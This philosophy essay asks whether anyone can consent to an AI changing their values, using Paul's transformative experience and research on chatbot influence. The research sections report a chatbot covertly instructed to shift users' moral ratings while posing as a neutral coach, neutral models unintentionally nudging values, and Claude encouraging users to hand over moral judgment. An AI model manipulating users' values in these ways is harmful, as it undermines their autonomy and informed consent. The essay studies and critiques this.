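# Transformative experience and consent to having one's values changed by AI

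## What are transformative experience and consent?

A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and changes what she most cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the idea its present form in a 2014 book, and others have since applied it to parenthood, religious conversion, prison and cochlear implants. A person who consents allows someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong her. Consent normally involves having some idea of what one is agreeing to, but a person who agrees to a transformative experience does not know what she will come to want. Conversations with AI systems raise this problem too, because they may be able to change people's moral outlook.

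In an invented case, a company invites a woman, Ruth, to talk with an AI system for an hour every evening for six months about her work, her family and what she owes to strangers. It candidly warns her that many people finish with different moral views, that it cannot predict which views, and that few go back to their old ones. Ruth reads the warning twice and signs. By the end, she thinks her devotion to her family was a kind of favouritism, and she gives away the money she had been saving for her parents' care. She is glad of the change, but she would have been horrified by it when she signed. Did her signature make it acceptable for the company to change her in this way?

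### Paul's two conditions

In Paul's best-known case, Dracula comes at midnight and offers you a single chance to become a vampire. In the version in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul, 2019), you have already toured castles in Romania and talked with Dracula's followers. A friend who has become a vampire is sure you will be happy too, but says you would have to become one to understand why. None of this tells you what being a vampire is like. The vampires' testimony is also suspect, because the bite may have changed what they want.

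Anyone who accepts has a kind of experience that is new to her, and she can find out what it is like only by having it. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. It is also personally transformative, because it changes one of her core preferences or her sense of what kind of person she is. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both. The epistemic condition applies to human beings as they are; Paul allows that some science-fiction device might let someone learn what an experience is like without having it.

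Tasting Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, normally meets only the epistemic condition. Nobody can work out its taste from a description, and hearing that it resembles Marmite helps only people who have eaten Marmite. But tasting it seldom changes what anyone lives for. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, makes an exception for Australians who have been away from home a long time.

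Paul thinks having a first child meets both conditions for most people. A prospective parent has never seen and touched her own newborn, or been through the exhaustion and hormonal changes that come with one (fathers have hormonal changes too). Looking after a niece is not similar enough to show her what this is like. Because she cannot know what having the child will be like, she cannot know which feelings and desires it will produce, including whether she will care less about her career, love her partner more, or still love the cat as much. On Paul's account, the new knowledge causes the new priorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* allows that the two may occur together without one causing the other. Paul grants that some parents do not change this deeply, but they could not have known that in advance.

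It is less clear than it looks whether Ruth's case fits, because talking is not a new kind of experience for her and no single evening need change anything. The closest parallel in the literature is probably love, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as transformation by small steps. Neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows transforms anyone, yet decades later a person looks back on a bond she could not have imagined. If Ruth's six months count, they count as this kind of gradual transformation, since she could foresee the talking but not living by the outlook she would have at the end of it. Paul discussed technology in similar terms on a 2021 podcast, the Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* The worry there was that if social media alters people's preferences, they have little basis for deciding beforehand whether to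 use it.

The epistemic half of the definition predates Paul's work. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, described a scientist, Mary, who learns every physical fact from inside a black-and-white room. When she gets out and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, so Jackson argued that the physical facts were not all the facts. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, denied that she learns a fact and held that she gains an ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. Jackson had already answered an earlier version of this view. He argued that Mary, once free, might worry about whether she really knows what other people's experiences are like, which would be strange if she had gained only an ability.

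Paul takes no side in this dispute, and its outcome hardly matters for consent. Whether Mary lacks a fact that nobody can convey in print or an ability that further facts cannot supply, a longer consent form does not help.

The main forerunner for the personal half is Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Her *Big Decisions* (2006) compares decision theory with Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. In an example from Oxford University Press (2021), a small decision is which of several identical boxes of corn flakes to take off the shelf. The shopper has nothing to deliberate about and just picks one. A big decision changes the person who makes it. Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as all his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring,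 and was happy. He had predicted the change correctly, so it is hard to say what mistake he made, if any. His earlier and later selves, meaning the same man before and after the change, have conflicting values and disagree about whether he chose well. Ullmann-Margalit does not side with either, but asks who is posing the question of whether he chose well and on whose behalf anyone could answer it.

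### What consent does

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd described consent as a power "to make an action right when it would otherwise have been wrong". Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, finds this slightly too strong. If you own a great painting and agree to let a neighbour burn it, the neighbour no longer wrongs you by burning it, but may still be doing something wrong, because people arguably have a general duty not to destroy great art. Your consent cancels a duty the neighbour owed to you, but leaves other duties in place, some of which may also be owed to you. For example, if a patient agrees to either of two operations, a surgeon who performs the one she believes is worse for the patient still wrongs the patient.

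At best, Ruth's signature removes her own complaint that the company changed her values without her permission. The company must still take reasonable care of her, and her signature has no bearing on anything it might owe her parents. Nor does her signature show that her new values are better than her old ones, since a change in someone's values can be legitimate, in the sense that it came about without wronging anyone, and still be a change for the worse.

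A prior question is whether the company needed her consent at all. People change each other's minds every day without asking permission, and consent is needed only where the act would wrong the person without it. This is obviously true of surgery and less obviously true of talk, but six months of nightly conversation with a product that its maker knows to shift people's morals looks more like an intervention than like ordinary conversation between friends. In medicine, consent is required for substantial interventions in a person's "body or her private sphere", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, and a person's deepest commitments seem as private as anything she has.

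Consent has this power only when it is valid. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, give the usual conditions: the person must be competent to decide, agree voluntarily, and understand what she is authorising. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, gives three examples of consent that is invalid because one of these conditions fails. In the first, a physician gives a patient a sedative that makes people think less clearly and worry less about risk, and the patient then agrees to an operation. In the second, an unjustly arrested protester agrees to join a research study after an officer threatens him with prison if he refuses. In the third, a man agrees to have his prostate removed, but his physician has not told him that the operation will make him sterile, which he is unwilling to become.

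Ruth was not drugged or threatened, so any defect in her consent must lie in her understanding. But her case differs from that of the man who lost his prostate, whose physician withheld a fact from him. The company told Ruth everything it knew, and she still lacked something it could not have told her.

Ruth's case also raises doubts about the reasons for requiring understanding. One common defence of informed consent, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, is that people are usually the best judges of their own good. But Ruth in autumn may not be the best judge of what will be good for her in spring. Another defence appeals to autonomy, the idea that a person should run her own life by her own plan, but the conversations may change Ruth's plan.

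### Values, preferences, beliefs and verdicts

Values are easy to confuse with beliefs, preferences and verdicts, which change much more readily. If the AI system convinces Ruth that fish feel pain, she has a new belief about how the world is. If she wants the lentils more than the cod on Friday, that is a preference, a passing wish about one thing. If someone asks her whether a restaurant may boil a lobster alive and she now answers no, she has given a verdict on one case.

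A value is a lasting commitment about what matters that guides a person's judgment across many situations. Ruth's values, in this sense, may not have changed at all. Perhaps she always cared about suffering wherever it occurred and has only learned that there is more of it. Her values would have changed if she had known for years that fish feel pain and had not minded, but now did mind, and if this showed in how she voted and shopped, and still showed a year later. A value can also change while the verdict it supports stays the same. Ruth might go on saying that people should visit their parents, but now only because their parents are lonely, when she used to say it because they are family.

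If a researcher gives people a moral dilemma before and after they chat with an AI system, and their answers differ, the study shows that their verdict on that dilemma changed. To find out whether their values changed, the researcher would need to test them on more dilemmas, of different kinds, over a longer period.

Paul's phrase is "core personal preference", which is much closer to a value than to a taste for a particular food. Some changes of belief go that deep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Saul on the road to Damascus, who came away with new beliefs and a completely different way of living. Values can also change without much argument. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves* cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values move towards those of the society they have joined. People seem to take moral change most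 seriously, and far fewer would ask about consent if conversations with AI changed only people's taste in films. In studies that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, people counted moral traits, along with personality, as the features most central to who someone is.

### The argument against consent

Put together, these ideas give an argument that Ruth's signature could not do what it was meant to do.

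1. A person's consent to an intervention is valid only if she understands what matters to her about its outcome.
2. Nobody can understand this about a transformative outcome before going through it.
3. Therefore nobody can validly consent to an intervention with a transformative outcome.

This goes further than Paul does. She claims that nobody can rationally decide to have a child on the basis of what she thinks it will be like. (Whether some other rule could make such a choice rational is a separate dispute.) That is a claim about rational choice, and people can validly consent to things they have chosen unwisely, so it supports a conclusion about consent only if premise 1 is added. The conclusion is also broad enough to cover an army recruit, a deaf adult who chooses a cochlear implant, and a patient who tries psychedelic therapy. Few people believe that a surgeon wrongs a deaf adult by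 fitting an implant at her request, which is a fair reason to suspect that one of the premises is false, though it does not show which one.

Philosophers dispute Premise 1 because they disagree about how much a person must understand to give valid consent. On a demanding view that Dougherty describes, she must understand the nature of the act, its purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives, or she has not authorised it autonomously. Millum and Bromwich require only that she know that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to agree to. Ruth probably meets these requirements. Dougherty himself holds that consent is invalid when it results from a person's not being well enough placed to decide, whoever is to blame for that. He is also inclined to think that she must understand at least the basic nature of the act, but he finds the case for this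 much weaker than others have supposed, because it seems possible to consent to a surprise, such as a birthday outing that might be a boat trip or a concert. Ruth's case differs in that she will not judge her new outlook by her old one, whereas someone who agrees to an outing will judge it by much the same tastes she had when she agreed. Whether this difference affects the validity of consent is an open question.

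Many of Paul's critics reject premise 2. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has at least some evidence about parenthood. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, hold that similar experiences give partial knowledge, often enough for a person to estimate rationally how much she would like the outcome. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, also argues that people can have partial knowledge of experiences they have not had, including those of people with very different lives. Paul is not persuaded by appeals to experience with other people's children. She replies to Harman that a person whose past really did teach her what parenthood is like had already had the relevant experience, so becoming a parent was not transformative for her. This reply is consistent, but it protects premise 2 by making the argument apply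 to fewer people, and someone would then have to show that Ruth is one of them.

The company could tell Ruth what share of past participants were glad they took part, but she may still not know her own chance of being glad. Sarah Moss, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, explains why. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who cannot rule out that she will decline an epidural does not know that her own chance is one half. Similarly, Ruth may not know which facts about her would put her in a group for which the company's figure is wrong.

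Even a perfectly reliable figure would not settle whose standards to judge the outcome by. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that everyone is glad to have looked into, though nobody can describe what they saw. It seems reasonable to look, but the box doesn't change people's values. Dracula's followers are glad too, and their gladness may itself be an effect of the bite. The man who feared becoming boring foresaw quite accurately what he would be like, but that did not tell him whether to use his present standards or his future ones. Premise 1 refers to what matters to the person about the outcome, which in a case like his or Ruth's could mean what matters to the earlier self or to the later one.

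## Do conversations with AI change people's values?

Ruth's case is invented, and the argument against consent would matter much less if nothing like it could happen. Researchers have found that a few minutes with a chatbot can change how people judge particular cases and briefly change which values they put first. Nobody has yet shown a lasting change like Ruth's in anyone's values, but the experiments are short and her change took six months.

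### Changing moral verdicts on purpose

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight short scenes of fairly bad behaviour, such as a judge taking a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant, or a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job. For each scene, they rated how immoral the behaviour was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again. Four of the conversations were about the scene, and the other four served as the control and were about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenes a third time.

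The participants did not know that the researchers had told the chatbot to move their ratings. If a participant's first rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to make her more lenient, for example by asking what pressure the wrongdoer was under or whether the harm could be undone. If the rating was below 5, it tried to make her stricter by bringing up foreseeable harm or the duties of the wrongdoer's role. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In the chatbot's instructions, the researchers described it as a neutral ethics coach and forbade it to reveal which way it was pushing.

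These are the average ratings of the people who came back:

| Conversation | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chat on a harmless topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The top row covers fewer people because the other 21 never gave a first rating below 5 to a scene they went on to discuss. The changes in the top two rows are statistically significant at both later points, and those in the bottom row are not. Teng and colleagues also report very large effect sizes, measured as Cohen's d, which divides the change in an average by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Their highest figure is 2.27 in the text and 2.07 in the abstract. Both look too high, since dividing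 the largest change in the table by the typical spread of those ratings gives roughly 1, which is still a large effect for a five-minute conversation.

A bigger worry is that the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway. Someone who gives the judge an 8 may just be in a stern mood, and on another day she would probably give a rating closer to her usual view. The control group's steady average does not rule out this effect, called regression to the mean, because high first ratings would drift down and low ones would drift up, which could leave the average unchanged.

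Teng and colleagues check for this in their supplement by separating the control ratings that started above 5 from those that started below it. Right after the conversation, neither group of control ratings had moved significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had worked on had moved in both directions. So regression to the mean does not explain the immediate change. After two weeks the picture is murkier, because the high control ratings had now fallen too (p = .005), although nobody had argued against them. (People probably remember a number they gave five minutes ago, but not one they gave two weeks ago.)

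The researchers take this as support for their conclusion, since the ratings that the chatbot had lowered held steady over the same two weeks. But they report no test of whether those ratings ended up further below their starting point than similar control ratings did, which they would need to show that persuasion lasted. Their overall index of persuasion was still higher than the control index at two weeks (p = .043), but high and low ratings cancel out in the control index as well. Some of the two-week change would probably have happened without the chatbot. Their claim that the effect grew stronger with time has even less support, because the second and third ratings do not differ significantly in either direction.

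Another problem is that the control conversations were about topics such as pets, so nobody in the control condition spent five minutes thinking about the judge. Perhaps five minutes of thought about almost any wrongdoing makes people's judgments less extreme, whatever the chatbot argues for. Researchers could help settle this by testing a chatbot that sometimes tried to raise a participant's rating from 7 to 9, or one that discussed the scene without taking a side.

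Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the control chatbot. This is weak evidence, since people can notice that a salesman is trying to persuade them and still like him. A better test would have been to ask participants whether they thought the chatbot had been trying to change their minds. The participants had all signed consent forms, but they knew only that the experiment involved eight rounds of conversation and some questionnaires, so they can hardly have agreed to the persuasion.

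Despite the paper's title, the ratings are judgments of particular cases, and a change in values should show up elsewhere too. The researchers also asked how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. The chatbot's overall effect on those answers was modest at first and gone after two weeks. People it had pushed to be stricter did want more punishment after two weeks, though not right after the conversation. The researchers reply that they had told the chatbot to target immorality, and that judgments about punishment work differently. That is fair, but a change that barely affects answers to the next question about the same scene doesn't look like a change in a lasting commitment.

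### Changing priorities without trying

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured something closer to values. They asked 200 adults in the United States to write advice on three dilemmas that real people had posted online. In one, a man could take a better-paid job in another city or stay where he and his partner liked living. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation.

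After each dilemma, the participants filled in a questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They read descriptions of people with different aims in life and rated how much they were like each one, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers used the ratings to compare "personal focus" (independence, new experiences, success and status) with "social focus" (tradition, security and care for others).

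Only the second dilemma involved AI. A quarter of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, a quarter with Claude and a quarter with Gemini, for up to ten minutes. The researchers told each model to be a "thinking partner" that did not advocate values or make recommendations. The remaining quarter read a fixed AI-written text that went over the considerations already in the dilemma.

Compared with the readers, people who had talked with an AI moved towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points (d = 0.37 to 0.51). All three models had this effect. The shift came mainly from people giving more weight to success and status, and they did not report caring much less about others. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the gap between the groups had almost closed. The whole session typically took 29 minutes, so most of the shift disappeared within minutes. Some of it remained,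 though, because about a third of the narrowing came from the readers, who were also drifting towards personal focus.

The cause of the shift is unclear. The talkers spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the readers, so extra thinking time may have contributed. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models carry a Western emphasis on personal achievement, which other researchers have found in their output. That would explain why three companies' models pushed people in the same direction, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

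Shifts of this size also occur without AI, and ten minutes with a chatbot seems to change people's values about as much as looking at ten pictures. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 experiments in which psychologists tried to change people's values. In one, ten pictures of Western culture moved people with a mixed Western and Chinese background towards personal focus (d = 0.40). In another, scenes from the film *Into the Wild* made viewers care more about the welfare of all people and nature (d = 0.40).

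The pictures were meant to shift people's values, though, while the thinking partner had instructions not to. A company like Ruth's therefore could not promise that a neutral AI system would have no effect on what its customers care about, at least for the rest of the evening. Customers might not notice the effect. Participants' opinions of the AI did not predict how much their values shifted. Rahman and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes. Most of them did not realise it, and warnings did not help, so Ruth's warning may not have protected her even though she read it twice.

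### Why one change lasted longer than the other

If part of the two-week change in Hong Kong was real, we need to explain why the American one faded so fast. The two experiments measured different things. A person can keep a milder verdict on the judge by remembering a single argument about him, but how she ranks success against loyalty depends on much more, including what she happens to be thinking about. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's underlying ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the values that are active while she makes a particular judgment. They think their chatbots affected the active ones.

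The Hong Kong participants also rated the same eight scenes every time, while the Americans were later given a new dilemma and new questions. The Hong Kong effect might have vanished too if the researchers had followed up with eight scenes that nobody had discussed.

The other obvious difference is that only one of the chatbots was trying to persuade anyone. Russo and colleagues describe a theory by Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin in which values can change in two ways. Something in a person's surroundings, such as a song, may bring a value to mind, but the effect wears off unless this happens repeatedly. A person may also consciously reconsider what matters to them, and that change is more likely to last. The thinking partner's effect looks like the first kind. The Hong Kong chatbot's effect is closer to the second, because it asked people for their reasons and then offered them new ones.

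An older experiment in the review suggests that this difference matters a good deal. Participants spent half an hour on an exercise meant to make them care more about other people. They read about the benefits of helping, recalled a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness is important. They rated such values higher right afterwards (d = 0.53), and in a follow-up experiment the effect was still there four weeks later (d = 0.43). Since this lasting change was in how participants rated values, rather than in their verdicts on cases, the American shift probably did not fade just because it was a shift in values.

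Neither of the AI experiments tested the corresponding combination, in which a chatbot argues for a value and also gets the user to argue for it. This would be the most worrying combination to test, and it is plausible, since a chatbot can easily ask someone to argue for kindness or ambition in her own words. One hypothesis in the review is that people are especially easy to sway in this way on values that everyone around them shares, because they have never had to work out why they hold those values.

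### Moral advice outside the laboratory

Experiments cannot show how people use AI when nobody has recruited them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. (Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.) They used AI to classify the conversations, so that no researcher had to read them.

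Among other things, they looked for what they call value judgment distortion, in which an AI system leads a person to a value judgment that is not authentic to her own values. In their example, someone deciding whether to support a building project believes that a forest matters. While discussing the project with an AI system, she comes under pressure, without realising it, to say that economic needs come first.

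A transcript doesn't show a person's authentic values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, which they found in conversations where the user hands her moral judgment over to the AI system. "Tell me if I'm a good person" is their example of a moderate case, and "I only trust your ethical guidance" of a severe one. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the potential was mild in about 1 conversation in 70, moderate in 1 in 210 and severe in 1 in 2,100. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the paper's illustrative figure, that would mean about 48,000 severe cases a day.

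These rates are rough. The AI classifier's rating was within one level of a human rater's more than 95 per cent of the time, but one level separates a rate of 1 in 210 from a rate of 1 in 2,100.

In a typical case, the user repeatedly asked whether she was in the wrong or whether her partner was manipulating her. Claude called her partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and she accepted the label. Users seldom pushed back. Getting moral advice this way is risky, but it may do no harm. Someone who asks whether she was rude at dinner may get the answer she would have reached by herself, or a better one.

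The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users acting on false beliefs or saying they regretted their actions. They found no actual value judgment distortion in the 1.5 million conversations. The regret they found came from about 50 cases in which people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Some said "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

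These people had acted against their values, which is different from having their values changed. Their regret suggests that they still held those values, because they were judging the messages by their own standards. Someone whose values had changed might regret nothing. Ruth is glad of her change, so her conversations would look like those of any satisfied user. Finding no cases in the data is therefore weak evidence that people like Ruth don't exist.

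Approval ratings have a similar weakness. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average where there were signs that users' value judgments or actions had gone against their own values, but stayed above average where users had taken on false beliefs. (This second set must have contained some actual value judgment distortion, though the main one did not.) People seem to enjoy being led astray until they notice it. However, users who rate conversations are not typical, and a thumbs-up may just mean that the advice was good.

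When Ruth gives away her parents' care money, she acts on her current values and against the ones she had when she signed. Whether her judgment is authentic depends on which set counts as hers, and the definition of distortion leaves that open. The definition works well for someone whose values stay the same while an AI system talks her out of acting on them.

### Can small changes add up to a transformation?

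None of this is transformative in Paul's sense, which requires both a change in core preferences and knowledge that only the experience could give. Rating the manager's favouritism 7 instead of 7.5, or caring a little more about success for a quarter of an hour, does not amount to a change in core preferences.

But Paul thinks love can transform a person even though no single step in it does. If so, showing that each conversation with an AI is harmless would not show that six months of them are harmless.

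Love shows only that small steps can add up, which they do only if each has a lasting effect. If the effect of every conversation is gone by morning, Ruth is back where she started after 180 evenings. Suppose instead that each evening shifts her by 0.4 points, as in the American experiment, and that 1 per cent of the shift remains the next morning. If these remnants simply accumulated, she would have moved 0.7 points after six months, nearly twice the effect of a single conversation. An experiment with 200 people could not have detected a remnant of 0.004 points. Nobody knows whether such remnants exist, and they may well shrink as the novelty wears off. Rahman and colleagues list this as a question for later research. Russo and colleagues report, however, that lasting value change is more likely when the event behind it is gradual and repeated, as Ruth's evenings were.

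Love also changes people through what it leads them to do, such as making plans together, meeting each other's friends and moving house. Conversations with AI could change people through what they do afterwards. If an early conversation leads Ruth to skip a family lunch and volunteer at a shelter instead, the people at the shelter may change her more than the AI system does. An experiment that measures her values straight after the conversation would not detect that later change.

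Slow change may still meet Paul's other condition, because small steps can be hard to foresee. The philosopher Amy Kind, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, thinks that a good enough imagination can work up by degrees from babysitting to parenthood, and perhaps Ruth could imagine her way from autumn to spring in the same way. But a babysitter knows roughly what parents do all day, whereas Ruth does not know which conversations she is going to have. The American participants' advice echoed the words and ideas of their own exchange more than those of someone else's exchange with the same model about the same dilemma, so even a friend who had finished the programme could not tell Ruth which steps to imagine.

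One may also doubt that talk alone can teach anyone what an experience is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites philosophers who count religious conversion as transformative, and notes that universities seem to promise transformation in their mission statements. University is probably the closest ordinary parallel to Ruth's six months, since students spend much of their time reading and talking, and their values tend to shift. But students also leave home, make new friends and fall in love, so the seminars may explain little of the change.

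The idea of gradual transformation could easily cover too much. Most people's values drift as they get older, and if every slow drift counted, reaching fifty would be a transformative experience. Perhaps it is one, but nobody needs to consent to it. A gradual change should count only if it came from the experience in question, and if the person at the end has core values, and an understanding of them, that she could not have grasped at the start. The size of the steps doesn't matter. On this view Ruth's change could be transformative, and her case would be a fair test of the argument against consent. (Whether one permission at the start could cover all the steps is a separate problem.)

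Only longer studies can show whether AI systems actually change anyone this much. None of the three studies followed anybody for more than 16 days. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained AI use, but describe them as studies of wellbeing. The longest experiment in the review by Russo and colleagues did not involve AI. In it, four people spent 180 days in a sealed habitat as practice for space travel. The researchers found that they came to care less about power and more about those close to them, but four people are too few to show much.

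A better study would randomly assign some people to months of conversation with an AI system and others to none. It would test both groups some weeks after the last conversation, using dilemmas the system had never discussed. It should also ask everyone at the start to predict their values at the end. If their predictions were accurate, even a large change would not be transformative in Paul's sense. The researchers would need participants to consent to a possible change in their values, but whether anyone can give that consent is disputed.

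## Can it be rational to choose a change in one's own values?

Many philosophers think a person can rationally choose an experience that will change her values, but they disagree about how she should decide. In the most detailed method, she must choose a number herself, and a different number can reverse the answer.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should pick the option with the highest expected value, where "value" is just a number for how good an outcome is. To calculate an option's expected value, a person rates each possible outcome, multiplies each rating by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a $100 bet on an American football team that has an even chance of winning. The bettor gains $105 if the team wins and loses $100 if it doesn't, so the expected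 value of the bet is 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50. Not betting has an expected value of zero, so under the theory she should bet. A more cautious person might prefer the option whose worst outcome is least bad and keep her money, but she would still need to know how good or bad each outcome was.

Ruth cannot say this about one of her outcomes, because she doesn't know what living with a new outlook would be like. Villiger (2024), in a survey also called *Transformative Experience*, explains why Paul thinks Ruth cannot complete the calculation. On Paul's account, a person rates an outcome by imagining herself in it, and she can do this only for kinds of experience she has already had.

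A second problem would remain even if someone told Ruth the missing rating, because her earlier and later selves would rate the new life differently. Suppose she rates her present way of life 8 out of 10. If the conversations change her, her earlier self rates the new life 3 and her later self rates it 9. She should decline if the 3 counts and accept if the 9 counts, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them.

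Villiger reports that some philosophers think there is nothing to settle, because standard decision theory uses only the preferences a person has when she decides, and so treats a transformative choice as just a very uncertain one. On this view the 3 counts and Ruth should decline. The view is consistent, but it also implies that the man who was afraid of becoming boring should have stayed childless, however happy he was going to be as a father. Ruth's present preferences may also include some concern for what she will want later, in which case she has to decide how much concern to have.

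### Borrowing the rating from other people

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa's example of a mystery box suggests a way to fill in the missing rating. Someone who has never looked inside the box still knows that she will be glad if she does, and this is all she needs for the calculation.

People's ratings of real experiences are more mixed. In the 2018 manuscript of his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew, who wrote the Cardiff University post on changing selves, treats a person's future rating of an experience as an ordinary uncertainty, like the weather. In a simplified example, 10 per cent of parents rate parenthood at 10, 60 per cent at 3, and 30 per cent at −12. Someone with no other evidence can use these shares as her own probabilities, which gives parenthood an expected value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 − 0.3 × 12, or −0.8. If she rates staying childless at 0, she should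 stay childless, even though 70 per cent of parents rate parenthood above 0.

Sometimes rougher information is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosopher Rachel McKinnon's argument about trans people who are severely depressed before they transition. They may not know what life afterwards will be like, but their present situation can be bad enough to make transitioning rational anyway. This reasoning doesn't help Ruth, who is already at 8.

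Paul objects that testimony can tell people how they would rate an experience without giving them any understanding of the experience itself. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul, 2019), she imagines telling a man who has been blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour if an operation gives him sight. He learns that he will like green, but not what it looks like. Paul thinks this matters partly because the operation may make it harder for him to get around and may change his marriage, so he would want to understand what he would gain in return. She also thinks that a person who relies only on other people's ratings is not making the choice authentically, as their own.

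Pettigrew replies that other people's ratings are evidence about what the person herself will come to value, so she still consults her own values when she uses them. She would hand the decision to others only if she did what the majority thought right regardless of her own view. This seems correct. People's own forecasts may also be better than Paul expects. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

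Paul gives a better argument against relying on other people when she doubts the vampires' testimony. She says that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems content afterwards too, and that this is no reason to have one. Past participants could solve the first problem by telling Ruth that her later self will rate the new life 9, but this leaves the second problem, which is why she should care now about a 9 from someone with those values.

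Sarah Moss doubts that it solves even the first, because a person may belong to a group for which the general figure is wrong. According to Pettigrew, Moss also holds that a probability can be a person's reason for acting only if she knows it. Ruth cannot rule out being in such a group, so on Moss's view the company's figure gives her no reason to sign.

Pettigrew finds this rule too strict. A doctor may have a treatment that cured 98 per cent of patients in a trial and made the other 2 per cent much worse. She can't rule out that her own patient belongs to some unlucky group either, but few people would conclude that the 98 per cent figure gives her no reason to prescribe it. He thinks she doesn't have to rule such groups out, as long as she takes them into account. Suppose the company tells Ruth that 90 per cent of participants were glad, but she suspects that people with elderly parents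 did worse. If she thinks the figure for people like her is equally likely to be 90 or 50 per cent, she can treat her own chance of being glad as 70 per cent. Moss could answer that Ruth still doesn't *know* that her chance is 70 per cent. That is true, but people sensibly take umbrellas without knowing everything that affects the chance of rain.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is to choose by whether one is curious about the new life, instead of trying to rate it. A person who has never eaten durian, a fruit many people love and many hate, cannot tell whether she will enjoy it, but she can tell whether she is curious. Paul thinks big choices can work the same way. *Choosing to be changed*, a paper that criticises this proposal, quotes her as saying that a person who becomes a parent rationally does it "in order to discover who you'll become". Someone who would rather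 not find out can rationally refuse. In the 2019 reply, Paul adds that such a person can refuse even if she would have been happier, because she prefers to stay as she is.

The proposal deals with both problems. Ruth doesn't need to know how good the new life is, and she already wants to find out when she makes the choice, so she doesn't have to decide between two sets of values.

However, discovery is only one thing that matters about an outcome. Pettigrew asks why a person should consider only discovery, rather than only the outcome's moral value or only its beauty. Villiger reports a dilemma that other critics have raised. If discovery is valuable because of how it feels, Ruth cannot know its value until she has made the discovery. If it is valuable for another reason, it is subject to Paul's own argument that the unknown feel of an outcome might be good or bad enough to outweigh whatever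 else a person knows about it.

Discovery also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options. A woman deciding between having a child and joining a convent would discover something either way. Paul says that she must choose which life to discover, but curiosity about both lives isn't a reason to pick one over the other.

Paul's proposal looks weaker when a decision affects other people. *Choosing to be changed* describes Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is thinking of volunteering at a hospital in wartime Syria. She cannot know what the work will be like or how it will change her. On Paul's proposal, she should ask herself whether she wants to find out. The paper argues that she has a better reason to go in her commitments to being a doctor and helping people in need, which it calls her practical identity. Such reasons are also easier to defend to the people a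 decision affects. Ruth's parents, for example, would find "I wanted to discover who I would become" a poor explanation of where their care money went.

The paper offers this as an addition to Paul's view, which allows for reasons other than discovery. But practical identity also has a limitation, because it belongs to the earlier self. It gives Julia a reason to go because going fits who she already is. Ruth is a devoted daughter, so her identity would give her a reason to avoid anything that might make her less devoted. Someone who always acted on such reasons would change only in ways she already approved of.

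### Growing into new values

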